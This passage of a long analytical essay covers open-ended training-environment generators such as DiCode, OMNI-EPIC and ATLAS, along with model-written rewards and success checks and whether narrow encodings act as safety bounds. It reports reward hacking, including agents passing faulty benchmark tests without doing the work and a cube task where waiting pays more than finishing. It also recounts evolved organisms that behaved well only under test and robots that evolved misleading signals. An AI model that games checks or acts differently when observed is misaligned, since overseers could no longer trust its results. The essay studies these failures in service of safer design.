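The full system beat ordinary training by about 17 per cent. Its agents made iron armour in 47 per cent of games, compared with 15 per cent for the best alternative. They also defeated gnome warriors in 15 per cent of games, which no agent trained by another method managed. All the agents are still far from mastering Craftax, since 48.55 points is about a fifth of the total.

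Ordinary training, which takes layouts at random, performed best among the methods that Mitsides and colleagues compared with DiCode. The other methods, including that of Rutherford and colleagues, could choose only the random seed that determines the terrain. Every seed in this game has the same recipes and the same order of skills, so no seed can give a beginner a head start on iron armour.

The wider format produced a large gain over ordinary training only when the generator also had information about the agent. DiCode scored barely higher than ordinary training when the generator had this information but could change only the goal, and no higher when it could change everything but lacked the information. A much smaller language model with the same format and information achieved only about 40 per cent of the full gain.

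However, the prompt in the version without feedback left out both the agent's results and the parent level, so the model had no earlier level to build on. The experiment can't show which omission did more harm.

These results also don't show that the generator needed code. Mitsides and colleagues criticize EnvGen's template for limiting what the model can express, but they didn't test a template in Craftax. The armour level above consists of a starting inventory, a few blocks at fixed positions and four rule settings, all of which would fit in a configuration file. The comparison with the goals-only version shows that changing the starting world and the rule settings helps. To find out whether code adds anything more, someone would have to give the same model the same feedback and a detailed template instead of code.

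The comparison also counts training steps rather than computing time. On the same type of hardware, a DiCode run took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9. Nearly half of DiCode's time went to recompiling the simulator for newly written levels. Autoverse stores its rules as arrays of numbers, so it should mostly avoid recompiling.

With eight seeds, the main result is unlikely to be due to chance, but all of the evidence comes from one game, Craftax, which may suit the method unusually well. Progress in Craftax depends on long chains of prerequisites, so an agent gains a lot from starting halfway along a chain. Control over the starting world might matter much less in a game without such chains.

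Mitsides and colleagues see the fixed engine as both a strength and a weakness. It keeps every level consistent with the real game, even when the language model makes a mistake. For example, the description of the harder armour level gives the requirement as at least one piece of coal, but the recipe needs three, and the engine applies the real recipe. It also, in their words, "bounds the scope of invention", because the model can rearrange the world of Craftax but can't yet give it new physical laws or mechanics.

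## When the generator also writes the reward and the success check

POET uses one human-written reward formula for every course it can generate. DiCode's levels likewise share Craftax's own rewards and one bonus formula. If agents start to behave badly in such a system, the designer can correct the reward for all tasks at once. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes a new reward function for every task, along with a new success check, which is code that tests whether the agent has completed the task. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes checking code for ten tasks in each of 1,000 applications.

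Writing many rewards changes how mistakes are spread. Suppose that any newly written reward has a 5 per cent chance of paying for the wrong thing, and that a system trains agents on 200 tasks. If all the tasks share one reward, there is a 95 per cent chance that every task is sound and a 5 per cent chance that every task is faulty. If each task has its own reward and the mistakes are independent, about 10 tasks will be faulty, and the chance that none is faulty is

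0.95^200 ≈ 0.00004.

The expected number of faulty tasks is 10 either way. But a fault that affects every task is hard to miss and takes one correction, while finding 10 faulty programs among 200 means reading or testing all of them. A single language model's mistakes are probably not independent, so the same misunderstanding may turn up in many tasks.

### The construction site program

One program that Faldor and colleagues published in full is called "Construction Site Cleanup". According to its description, five bricks, five metal scraps and five wooden planks lie around a building site. The robot must carry each piece to the bin for its type and return to its starting position, while avoiding a moving bulldozer and excavator. It can carry only one piece at a time.

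The program keeps two flags for each piece of debris, picked and placed, and sets them roughly as follows:

`if touching(robot, piece): picked = True`

`if picked and touching(piece, matching_bin): placed = True`

The code departs from the description in several places:

| Part of the task | Description | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up | The robot picks up a piece | The robot touches the piece |
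| Carrying | One piece at a time | No test |
| Placing | The piece is in the matching bin | The piece touches the matching bin, which is a solid box with no opening |
| Finishing | All pieces are in their bins and the robot is back at the start | All 15 placed flags are set and the robot is within a metre of the start |
| Final reward | A large reward for completing the task | 100 points at every time step while the finishing conditions hold |

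The flags also stay set until the episode ends, so a robot could touch all 15 pieces first and then push several against a box together. A plank that bounced off its box would still count as placed. The robot may not have to push the pieces itself. The program represents the excavator as a ball that moves in a circle and passes through the metal bin every 20 seconds. If the robot had touched a metal scrap earlier and the ball then knocked it against the bin, the robot would get the 10 points for placing it.

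The program may still be a sensible adaptation of a bad description. This robot can't lift anything, so it could not have completed a task that followed the description exactly, but it might be able to push debris against boxes. Even so, a robot that passed would have learned to push, while the archive would record that it had learned to pick up, carry and sort. The generator sees archived descriptions when it proposes further tasks, although it also sees the code.

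The success check doesn't catch any of this. It tests whether all the placed flags are set and the robot is near the start, which is exactly the condition for the 100-point reward. The reward function sets those flags, so the check inherits every fault in how it sets them.

This task comes from the long run without training, so no agent trained on it. The program therefore shows that the flaws exist, but not that an agent would exploit them.

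### How much a separate success check helps

Faldor and colleagues argue that a success check is less open to reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the designer wanted. The agent trains on the reward, not the check, so it has no direct incentive to satisfy the check in an unintended way. The check can also be simpler than the reward. In a running task, the reward might combine speed with smooth leg movements, while the check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point.

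Another of their published programs shows how this can work. The robot has to push a cube into a target zone. It earns 1 point for every time step it survives and 10 points when the cube arrives, but the cube's arrival also ends the episode. With the discount factor used in training, 0.997, a steady point per step is worth up to

1 / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 333 points.

An agent that has pushed the cube to the edge of the zone would therefore get more reward by waiting there than by finishing. The success check would correctly record a failure, because it tests the cube's position, not the agent's reward. The check is slightly loose, since the description requires the whole cube to be inside the zone and the code tests only its centre. A later program in the same run, for almost the same task, removes the incentive to wait by letting the episode continue after the cube arrives.

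The protection disappears when the reward and the check rely on the same faulty test. In a third program, the robot must push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The 10-point reward for the jump and the success check both test only whether the robot is touching the wall, so a robot that drives into the wall's side earns the reward and passes the check. It could then back away and hit the wall again for another 10 points. This task comes from a run that included training, but the code alone can't show whether an agent used this shortcut.

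The same model writes the reward and the check together from one description, so it isn't surprising that they share mistakes. The hand-written examples in the prompt use contact tests for tasks where touching is the goal, such as pressing a button. The model may also have copied these tests into tasks where touching isn't enough.

The success check also affects later training, even though the agent never receives its result as a reward. It determines which tasks the archive lists as learned and which policies later agents can start from. When an agent fails, the model may revise the whole program, including the check, and a more lenient check would turn a failure into a success. A system that runs long enough could therefore accumulate tasks with lenient checks even if no agent tried to exploit them.

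Faldor and colleagues first tried a more independent judge, a model given one snapshot of the robot per second along with the description and code. They found such models too inaccurate at the time but expected them to improve.

Fifty people watched videos of the robot attempting tasks, read the task descriptions and judged whether it had succeeded. Their judgements agreed with the generated checks 72.7 per cent of the time. That is low for code that determines what counts as learned, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the videos showed successes. In the run that Faldor and colleagues describe in most detail, the checks passed 16 of 22 attempted tasks. If the videos had the same mix, a viewer who called every attempt a success would also agree with the checks 16/22 = 72.7 per cent of the time. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that the overall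 percentage is weak evidence that the checks are accurate. The percentage also doesn't show whether the checks are too lenient or too strict.

### Faulty checks in benchmarks

Much larger audits of success checks exist for language-model agents. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent types commands into a computer and an automatic test decides whether it has done each task. The auditors told three leading models to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work, but did not show them the test code. A language model then judged whether each attempt that passed was an exploit or a genuine solution.

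The models found exploits in 409 of the 1,860 environments, or 22 per cent. They also found exploits in 47 of the 89 environments in Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare leading models. People checked the first 49 environments with a reported exploit and found no false alarms. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6 per cent.

The count also depends on how strictly an exploit must be confirmed. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) presents an earlier dataset from the same project. The researchers kept 331 tasks, only 14 of them from Terminal Bench 2.0, after more than 40,000 attempts, a second round of attacks and some manual checks. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a later version of that benchmark revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

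In the most common kind of exploit, the agent submitted work that passed every test but did nothing useful. Some tests checked only for a sign that the work had been done, such as specific text in a file, rather than for its effect. The construction site program has the same flaw, since it counts touching a brick as picking it up.

Of the 409 exploitable environments, 238 came from SETA, a collection of automatically built tasks. The models found exploits in 17 per cent of the 1,376 SETA tasks in the audit, compared with 35 per cent (171 of 484) in the other four benchmarks combined. The collections differ in difficulty and subject, so this isn't a fair comparison of how the tasks were made, but it doesn't support the idea that automatic construction is the main source of faulty checks. Established coding benchmarks have problems too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired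 or removed 480 of 731 tasks, some because the instructions contradicted the tests.

The audit measured what a model can do when told to look for exploits, and a model may find fewer during ordinary training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve models playing text games with planted flaws exploited those flaws in 17.2 per cent of runs on average.

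Some faults do reach training data without any such instruction. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 software fixes that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. They came from a set that another team had used to train a coding agent. No person labelled the fixes, but a language model judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong, and two further model reviews put the figure between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent.

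Rajan also found that the measured fault rate depends on which model searches for faults. Claude Sonnet 4 found fixes that passed the check but behaved differently from the correct fix in 22.4 per cent of 49 coding tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8 per cent. A check that seems sound when training begins may therefore fail as the agent becomes more capable.

Model-written checks can also be too strict. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to reject known wrong fixes, 61.9 per cent of those tests rejected the correct fix. In a training loop, a check that rejects correct solutions makes a solvable task look impossible, so the system may discard a useful environment or keep simplifying it.

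A faulty check doesn't always do much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same small language model twice on 250 programming tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. Wrongly rewarded answers did not become more common as training went on, which suggests the tests were accepting mistakes the model already made and the model was not learning to exploit the tests.

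That result is reassuring for small models and short training. Zhang used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained them for 400 steps, which may be too little for them to discover a deliberate exploit. The fault in the wall task is also much easier to find, because driving into the wall is simpler than climbing over a box and earns the same reward.

### Comparing generated and hand-written rewards

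There seems to be no study that measures how often people and language models write faulty rewards for the same tasks. The nearest comparison, by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measures how well agents perform after training with each kind of reward. It covers thirteen existing tasks. For most of them, the task's own success test supplies the score, so the writer of the new reward had no influence over it. Some of the results were:

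| Task | Original reward only | Generated in one attempt | Generated and revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The figures are success rates, averaged over ten training runs. For the revised rewards, the model saw the results of short trial runs and could rewrite its code up to three times. Neither people nor the model wrote better rewards overall, and Wang, Tang and colleagues don't claim that either did. On the last two tasks, every added reward lowered the average success rate.

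However, success on the locked-door task depended almost entirely on which reward function the model wrote. The estimated standard deviation in success rate was 47.5 percentage points between different generated rewards, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same reward. One function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent learned to walk in circles. It earned a high reward but succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

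The task's success test revealed that problem because it was written separately from the reward. If the same model had written both, and had counted steps in both, the agent would have appeared to succeed. These runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so newer models may write more reliable rewards.

### Reward machines

A system can also generate new goals without letting the generator write arbitrary reward code. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, whose system ATLAS generates goals together with grid levels, describe each goal as a reward machine. This is a small diagram of stages, in which particular events move the agent from one stage to the next. Formally, it is a list

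⟨U, P, δ, R, u₀, u_A⟩

where U is a finite set of stages, P is a finite set of events and δ gives the next stage from the current stage and the events that are true at that moment. R gives the reward for each move between stages, u₀ is the first stage and u_A is the stage that means the task is complete. A separate labelling function works out from the agent's observation which events are true.

The instruction "go to a ball, then go to a red square" needs three stages:

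`start → [in front of a ball] → ball reached → [in front of a red square] → complete`

The agent earns 1 point for reaching the last stage and nothing before that. Standing in front of the red square first has no effect, because the machine's current stage requires the ball.

The designers of ATLAS defined three kinds of event: the agent is in front of an object, is carrying an object, or can see two objects next to each other. An event can specify a ball, square, key or door, one of six colours or any colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The "in front of" events alone number 49. A sequence of five of them can be chosen in

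49⁵ ≈ 282 million

ways, so a short vocabulary still allows a great many goals.

The advantage is that people define each event once. If the code for "carrying a key" is carefully tested, the event means the same thing in every generated task. OMNI-EPIC's model had to write a new definition of "picked up" for the construction site program. A mistake in the labelling function would affect every task that used the event, but one correction would fix them all. Software can also check a machine before training, for example by confirming that some route leads to the final stage and that only this stage gives a reward.

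Such a check doesn't guarantee that the agent can do the task. A machine might require the agent to open a red door in a level that has no doors, or to use a key it can't reach. When ATLAS sampled goals and levels separately, most combinations were impossible, and agents trained on random combinations solved almost nothing. Agents did far better when the system favoured combinations where it estimated they could still improve. One version started with one-step goals in single-room levels with one object, and produced harder problems only by editing earlier ones. It performed about as well as the versions that started with varied problems.

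A reward machine can only use the events on its list, so no ATLAS goal can involve noise or speed. The reward R depends only on the two stages, so it can't grow with the distance the robot covers or the care it takes. The number of stages is finite, which rules out goals that need unlimited counting, such as making two piles equal whatever their size.

Even a finite task can need a large machine. For the construction site, the machine would have to track how many bricks, scraps and planks the robot had delivered, each from 0 to 5. That takes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 stages, not counting any needed to track what the robot is carrying. A computer can easily handle a machine of this size, but a person couldn't check it at a glance. The machine could, however, enforce the rule about carrying one piece at a time, if the designer had defined an event for carrying two.

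A precise goal can still be a bad one. In the delivery robot's corridor, a reward machine with an event for hitting an obstacle could reward the robot for every collision, much as `reward = contacts` does. The designer could set a hard bound against this by leaving the event out, but then the generator could no longer specify a careful delivery either, because that goal depends on the same event.

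## Was the narrow encoding a safety bound?

A designer may leave collisions out of a reward machine to stop a robot from learning to hit things. But POET's obstacle courses contain no people, weapons or computers because the encoding describes only the ground, not because anyone left them out for safety. One might conclude that narrow encodings have been protecting people by accident, and that generating environments as code removes this protection.

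That argument has five premises:

1. A parameter space excludes whole kinds of task, whatever the generator's reward.
2. The excluded kinds include the dangerous ones, which would give an agent harmful skills or aims.
3. An agent that trains only on the permitted tasks doesn't acquire harmful skills or aims.
4. Program code removes the exclusion.
5. Nothing equivalent takes its place.

If a narrow parameter space excludes dangerous tasks, and agents can't become dangerous without them, then the narrow encoding was a safety bound, even if nobody intended it as one. If encoding environments as code removes that exclusion and nothing replaces it, then systems like OMNI-EPIC have lost the bound. This argument holds only if the narrow encoding excluded nearly all dangerous tasks. If it excluded nine kinds but allowed a tenth, an agent could still learn from the tenth.

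### Who makes this argument

The full argument seems to be inferred from papers that each contain part of it. Papers about encodings mostly treat narrowness as an obstacle to creativity. Faldor and colleagues criticize earlier generators for being confined to predefined, often narrow ranges of environments, and propose representing environments in code instead. In their introduction, they mention safety risks unique to open-ended algorithms but don't connect them to the encoding.

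Clune also discusses POET's encoding separately from safety. He criticises the encoding for what it can't produce, while his safety concerns are about automating the creation of AI as a whole. He expects researchers to have less control over an AI that an algorithm generates than over one they build piece by piece, and thinks its values are less likely to match human values. He thinks researchers would probably also understand it less well, though large networks may be so hard to understand anyway that the difference won't matter.

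Clune's top concern is a runaway process. Once someone combines the right ingredients with enough computing power, progress could jump, and the researcher might recognise the decisive experiment only afterwards. In 2019 he thought this was unlikely soon. He still recommended the research, along with safety work devoted to it, partly because he expected others to pursue it anyway.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) say that the designer of an open-ended system controls its products only indirectly, by setting incentives and starting conditions, much as a regulator does for an economy. They find mixed evidence on how well this works. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged the local ecology without solving the problem they were brought in to solve. They list how a change of encoding affects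 what a system discovers as a question for future research, so they did not regard a narrow encoding as a proven safeguard.

Hughes and colleagues come closest to making the safety argument. They write that the leading open-ended systems operate in narrow simulations, and that understanding the dangers becomes critical as AI trains in broader simulations or acts in the real world. This suggests that narrowness has kept the danger low. But they mention broader simulation and real-world deployment together, so it isn't clear how much of the safety they would attribute to the encoding. Elsewhere they treat the same narrowness as a defect, calling the environment parameterisation the key limitation on POET's open-endedness and noting that the agent trained in XLand 2.0 stopped showing much that was new after about a month of training. They regard steering open-ended systems as an unsolved problem,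 because such systems often have no clear objective to adjust and are unpredictable by design.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, are the most worried about control. They argue that any guidance for an open-ended system will go out of date as the system and its environment change. They also propose a trade-off in which a system can't have speed, novelty and safety all at once. They support this with examples, such as drug discovery needing more caution than games, but not with measurements. Still, they think fixed rules can help. They write that a rule that cuts off part of the search space reduces creativity but leaves the system free to explore the rest. A hard bound in the encoding would be one way to enforce such a rule.

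### A guarantee that doesn't depend on prediction

The strongest of the five premises is that a parameter space excludes whole kinds of task. POET's generator can't propose an environment with a door, whatever the reward. This guarantee is valuable because it doesn't depend on predicting what the generator will do, which Sheth and colleagues consider impossible.

Their reasoning starts from the definition of open-endedness that Hughes and colleagues proposed. Let M_t be an observer's predictive model after seeing t of the system's products, and let L(M_t, A) be the model's error on a product A. The system counts as novel if, for any times t < t′, there is a later time t* with

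E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)].

A product that is harder to predict always comes later. If a larger error means that the observer gave the product a lower probability, there will always be a later product that the observer considered less likely than the ones before it. Sheth and colleagues conclude that people can't foresee whether the products will be safe. Their example is a system for scientific discovery that eventually produces the recipe for a dangerous virus.

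However, people can know something about every environment a generator produces without being able to predict the next one. Enhanced POET's networks can generate an endless variety of landscapes. An observer might be surprised by each new landscape and still be certain that it contains no door, no one to deceive and no computer to break into.

A small parameter space can't meet the definition indefinitely. Suppose the corridor generator produces a fixed sequence of its 704 environments, with repeats. An observer whose model stays fixed can have at most 704 different prediction errors, so once the corridor with the largest error has appeared, no later corridor can be harder to predict. The unpredictability that worries Sheth and colleagues is therefore limited in such a system.

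The guarantee depends on the engine behaving as the designer believes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues) collects first-hand accounts of programs that evolved in ways their makers did not expect. One comes from a 1997 university class in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One student entered an evolved neural network whose output format could specify extremely distant squares, and it won many games by immediately playing such a move. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The rules cover only marks on a grid, so a designer who listed what they could describe would have missed that the environment also included the other programs' memory.

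### Dangerous tasks on both sides of the line

The premise that the excluded tasks include the dangerous ones is much weaker. Designers mostly chose their ranges and features for convenience. POET left stairs out of its main experiments, and Gilewicz and colleagues set their terrain ranges so that random courses would suit one particular robot. These choices exclude swimming, algebra and music along with anything harmful, and they are very unlikely to separate safe tasks from dangerous ones.

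A narrow world may not be a safe one. Some researchers might try to speed up progress by copying the competition of natural evolution, and Clune fears that agents in such a world could develop violence, deception or hatred because those traits helped them survive. The designer might not notice that the incentives encouraged this. A simple world with two agents and a scarce resource may be enough for it to happen.

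Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment of about this size. Small wheeled robots, some real and some simulated, had to find food and avoid poison. Both were large red lights that a robot could tell apart only up close. Each robot had a blue light it could switch on and off. In some cases, once robots treated blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to shine blue near the poison. In other experiments, the researchers expected competing robots to keep their lights off to avoid helping their rivals. Some robots instead lit up when they found the food, then hid the signal by driving behind the food.

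A few numbers could describe that arena, and its rewards depended only on food and poison. The robots need not have intended to mislead anyone, and their signals would be harmless anywhere else. But even in this very simple environment, misleading others increased a robot's reward.

A narrow encoding doesn't always exclude deceptive competition. POET's encoding does, because each course has one walker, but XLand's fixed vocabulary allows several players, each with a goal.

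Some of the danger may also come from the reward rather than from what the world contains. Faldor and colleagues give the example of two tasks in the same simulated world, which contains a robot, a ball and a moving target. One reward function rewards the robot for hitting the target with the ball, and the other penalises it for any contact with the target while it steers the ball past. If the target were a model of a person, the first task would be harmful, and an encoding with a fixed reward for avoiding contact would exclude it even though the robot, the ball and the person were all present. For safety, the fact that many parameter spaces fix the reward may therefore be more useful than the fact that they leave out objects.

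### What agents learn from permitted tasks

Even an encoding that excluded every task designed to teach harm would not settle what agents learn from the remaining ones. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which goals can come apart:

- The **ideal objective** is what the experimenter actually wants, which usually includes not causing harm.
- The **explicit incentives** are what the algorithm rewards or selects for.
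- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents themselves pursue.

Their main example is biological evolution. Even if we imagine that its ideal objective was to produce beneficial intelligence, its explicit incentive was only for survival and reproduction. Human desires differ from both. Hunger helped our ancestors get enough energy, but it contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

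In the delivery corridor, the designer might want prompt and careful delivery, while the reward is one point for reaching the target. If the target were at the far end in most training corridors, a robot might learn to head for the far end whatever its instructions, even though all of those corridors would be within the permitted range. The encoding limits the situations in which the reward applies, but it doesn't make the reward match what the designer wants, or make the agent's aims match the reward.

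Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the first of these gaps is especially hard to close in open-ended search. Someone who wants an accurate classifier in ordinary machine learning rewards accuracy, but the explicit incentive in open-ended search is often a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something valuable. They don't consider every gap harmful. They think much of what people value, including justice and art, exists because humans stopped pursuing reproduction above all else.

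An experiment by Charles Ofria, also in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, shows how an unwanted behaviour can arise without any task that teaches it. Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. He needed to stop them from just getting faster at copying, so he paused the system at each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent.

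Copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they appeared harmless in the test but copied themselves quickly outside it. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some still got through the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

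These organisms were far too simple to have a plan, and what they evolved was useless outside the experiment. But a capable agent that behaved well only under test conditions would be a serious problem, and the organisms evolved this behavior without a deception task. Something similar can happen in ordinary programming tasks, where a training system would reward an agent for exploiting a faulty test.

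The premise is more convincing for skills than for aims. POET's agents can only move their legs, so they could not write a fraudulent email, whatever their aims. Hughes and colleagues note that AlphaGo is superhuman only at Go. An agent that starts with no knowledge and trains in one narrow world usually ends up with narrow skills.

Even this limit would weaken if Clune's hope for simulated training came true. He expects that a sufficiently rich set of virtual worlds could produce a general learner that, once put into a robot, would quickly learn to act in the real world. We could then infer little from its training tasks about what it might later learn to do.

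The training environments of a language-model agent do not determine everything it can do. The Qwen3 models trained in Agent World Model's imitation shops and booking services had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and the skills they practised in those environments carried over to real tool servers. For such agents, a narrow encoding limits which behaviours the training rewards, but it can't remove skills the model already has.

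A direct test would train the same agents with the same incentives and computing time, once with a narrow encoding and once with a wide one, and check both groups for deceptive or destructive behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments that could be adapted for this. One is to run a system for a while, split it into several copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies drift apart. No published study seems to have compared encodings in this way.

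### What code removes and what it leaves

Code removes some of the narrow encoding's limits but not others. OMNI-EPIC's programs can add objects and rewards that POET could not, but its simulator and robot stayed the same throughout the published experiments. Agent World Model's agents can still only call tools. Describing a world in code doesn't by itself give the agent a new way to act on anything outside that world. But these remaining limits aren't guaranteed to hold unless something outside the generated program enforces them.

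The engine can matter more for safety than whether the description is a program. Suppose a generator only chooses which of 100 live websites an agent uses. Its encoding is a parameter space with 100 entries, which a person could read in a few minutes, but the agent's actions would affect real companies and their customers. A generator that writes thousands of lines of Python for a sealed simulator has a far wider encoding but less effect on the outside world. Clune and Hughes et al. both discuss using the internet as a source of training tasks, which would add variety that no designer had to list. Copying images and textbook problems from the web into a simulator would be much less risky than letting an agent act on live sites.

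We can therefore separate three changes that people might describe together as "moving to code":

| What the designer allows | What becomes possible | What can still limit the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the objects and their movement | Doors, moving targets, simulated people | A fixed reward, the simulator and the agent's actions |
| Code for the reward as well | Goals that nobody checked, including harmful ones | The simulator and the agent's actions |
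| A choice of simulator, or access to live systems | New ways for the agent to observe and act | Whatever limits the computer or network enforces |

OMNI-EPIC made the changes in the first two rows and proposes a choice of simulator as future work. The argument that code removed a safety bound is strongest for the reward, because a single human-written reward used to apply to every task.

### A language model's training as a new bound

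The last premise, that nothing replaces the old exclusion, doesn't account for the generator. OMNI-EPIC relies on a language model that learned from human text and uses it to judge which tasks are interesting, whereas a search that mutates code at random has no information about what people do or care about. Such a model would never write most of the programs that are possible in Python. Developers usually also train these models to refuse some harmful requests. In practice, the tasks that OMNI-EPIC proposes may therefore cover a much smaller range than its encoding allows. Many of the tasks in its long run were versions of familiar human activities.

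However, people are often interested in harmful things, and they write a great deal about wars, burglaries and scams. OMNI-EPIC's prompt describes novelty, surprise and usefulness as signs of an interesting task, and a simulated burglary could have all three.

The bound is also soft, because the model only makes some tasks less likely. OMNI-EPIC's model proposed carrying and stacking tasks even though its prompt had ruled them out, so prohibiting a task doesn't guarantee that the model won't propose it. A model may refuse obviously harmful tasks more reliably, but harm is harder to detect when each task looks innocent, as when one teaches a robot to open locked doors and another teaches it to stay out of a guard's sight.

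A developer can shift this bound without changing the encoding, either by switching to a language model that refuses less or by training the existing one to propose tasks that earn a higher novelty score. In the published version of OMNI-EPIC, no reward altered the model's weights, so only the prompts and the examples from the archive pushed it toward novel tasks. A system that also trained its generator would be more likely to weaken any restraint the model had learned.

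The usual ways of scoring tasks do little to keep out harmful ones either. Clune suggested rewarding the generator when agents trained in earlier environments learn a new one faster than untrained agents do, and still have something to learn there. A series of increasingly difficult locks to pick would satisfy both conditions. A learnability score measures how often the agent succeeds, regardless of what the task is. Designers can add filters and isolate the generated programs, but they have to do so deliberately, whereas the narrow encoding excluded harmful tasks automatically.

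### The risks of staying narrow

The argument also leaves out the dangers of narrow training. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it never encountered anything fragile during training. Its training environment might have been entirely safe because nothing in it could be harmed, but this also meant the robot had no chance to learn to be careful.

Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from such failures, when an agent moves from a simulation to a real setting that differs from it. They suggest using POET to study this with few resources, by training walkers in the usual simulator and testing them in one with altered physics. The agents that Parker-Holder and colleagues trained without stairs usually failed on stairs, which is a mild example of the same weakness. That failure was harmless in simulation,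 but a delivery robot that fell down stairs could hurt someone.

The original 704 corridors could not teach the delivery robot to stop for a person, however well the generator chose among them. A wider encoding can include the missing lessons. The generator could put people in the corridor and have them step out from doorways, drop things or walk slowly. Faldor and colleagues mention a task in which a robot has to finish an obstacle course quickly without touching red objects.

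Despite their concerns, Sheth and colleagues see uses for open-ended methods in safety work. Some researchers already use them to generate varied hostile prompts for language models, then train the models to withstand them. Sheth and colleagues suggest going further and using one open-ended system to look for harmful things that another might produce. The searching system would need an encoding wide enough to describe the harmful cases. If that encoding is program code, people can also read the cases.

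None of this shows that wider training makes agents safe. An encoding that includes simulated people can describe a task that rewards helping them and another that rewards running them over. But a designer could let the generator freely vary the people, doors and obstacles in the corridor while keeping a fixed, human-written reward that penalises every collision with a person. The robot would then meet far more situations, and as long as the reward detected collisions correctly, the generator still could not create a task that rewarded harm.

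Sheth and colleagues acknowledge several objections to acting on safety now. Strict limits might stifle progress, and current systems may be too weak to do much damage, so safety work could wait. Others might think open-ended systems are so uncontrollable that safety measures are pointless. This last objection seems wrong about hard bounds, which do work on the things they cover. The objection about weak systems was reasonable for POET's walkers but is much less reasonable for language-model agents that can operate real software.

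### The premises that survive

Each of the five premises contains something true, but most of them need to be weaker:

| Original premise | Version that survives |
|---|---|
| A parameter space excludes whole kinds of task | True, if the engine behaves as the designer believes |
| The excluded kinds include the dangerous ones | They include some dangerous tasks by accident, along with many harmless ones and some that would teach caution |
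| Agents that train only on permitted tasks don't acquire harmful skills or aims | Plausible for the skills of small agents that start with none, doubtful for aims, and false for the skills of language models |
| Code removes the exclusion | It removes limits on objects and often on rewards, but the simulator and the agent's actions can stay fixed |
| Nothing equivalent takes its place | A language model's training supplies a soft bound, and a hard one exists only if someone builds it |

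A narrow encoding lets designers rule out certain tasks without predicting, reading or testing what the generator proposes. Environments written in unrestricted code lose much of that guarantee. It is unclear how much safety the guarantee provided, because most agents trained under it were too limited to do serious harm in any environment.

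## Checks and limits that can replace a bound on the encoding

A computer can use two comparisons to check that a corridor is between 5 and 20 metres long, and the result is always correct. Designers who let a generator write code lose this kind of check for many of the properties they care about. For example, whether a program rewards collisions depends on what it does when it runs.

### Rice's theorem

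Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 that limits what algorithms can check about programs. A program computes a function that maps each input to the program's output and is undefined where the program runs forever. Let F be any set of such functions. If some programs compute functions in F and others compute functions outside it, then no algorithm can determine in finite time, for every program, whether its function is in F.

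F might contain every reward function that never pays the robot for hitting an obstacle. Suppose someone had a checker that always recognised these functions. Take any program M and write the reward function

`run M, then return contacts`

This function rewards contacts if M eventually stops and gives no reward otherwise. The checker's answer would therefore show whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every possible M, so the checker can't exist.

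The theorem applies only to what programs do, not to how they are written, so a checker can easily find out whether a reward line contains the word `contacts`. It rules out only a single procedure that works for every program, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is sound. It also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory.

If episodes have a fixed time limit, a checker could in principle try every sequence of actions. Suppose the corridor has no random events, the robot has three actions and an episode lasts 20 steps. There are then 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. A computer that tests a million sequences a second would need about an hour to check whether any of them earns a reward for a collision. With 100 steps there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences, and the same computer would need more than 10³⁴ years.

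A restricted interface can make exhaustive checking practical again. Suppose the position, speed and contacts that the corridor's reward line can read are whole numbers from 0 to 20, 0 to 4 and 0 to 10. For a given target, the line then has only

21 × 5 × 11 = 1,155

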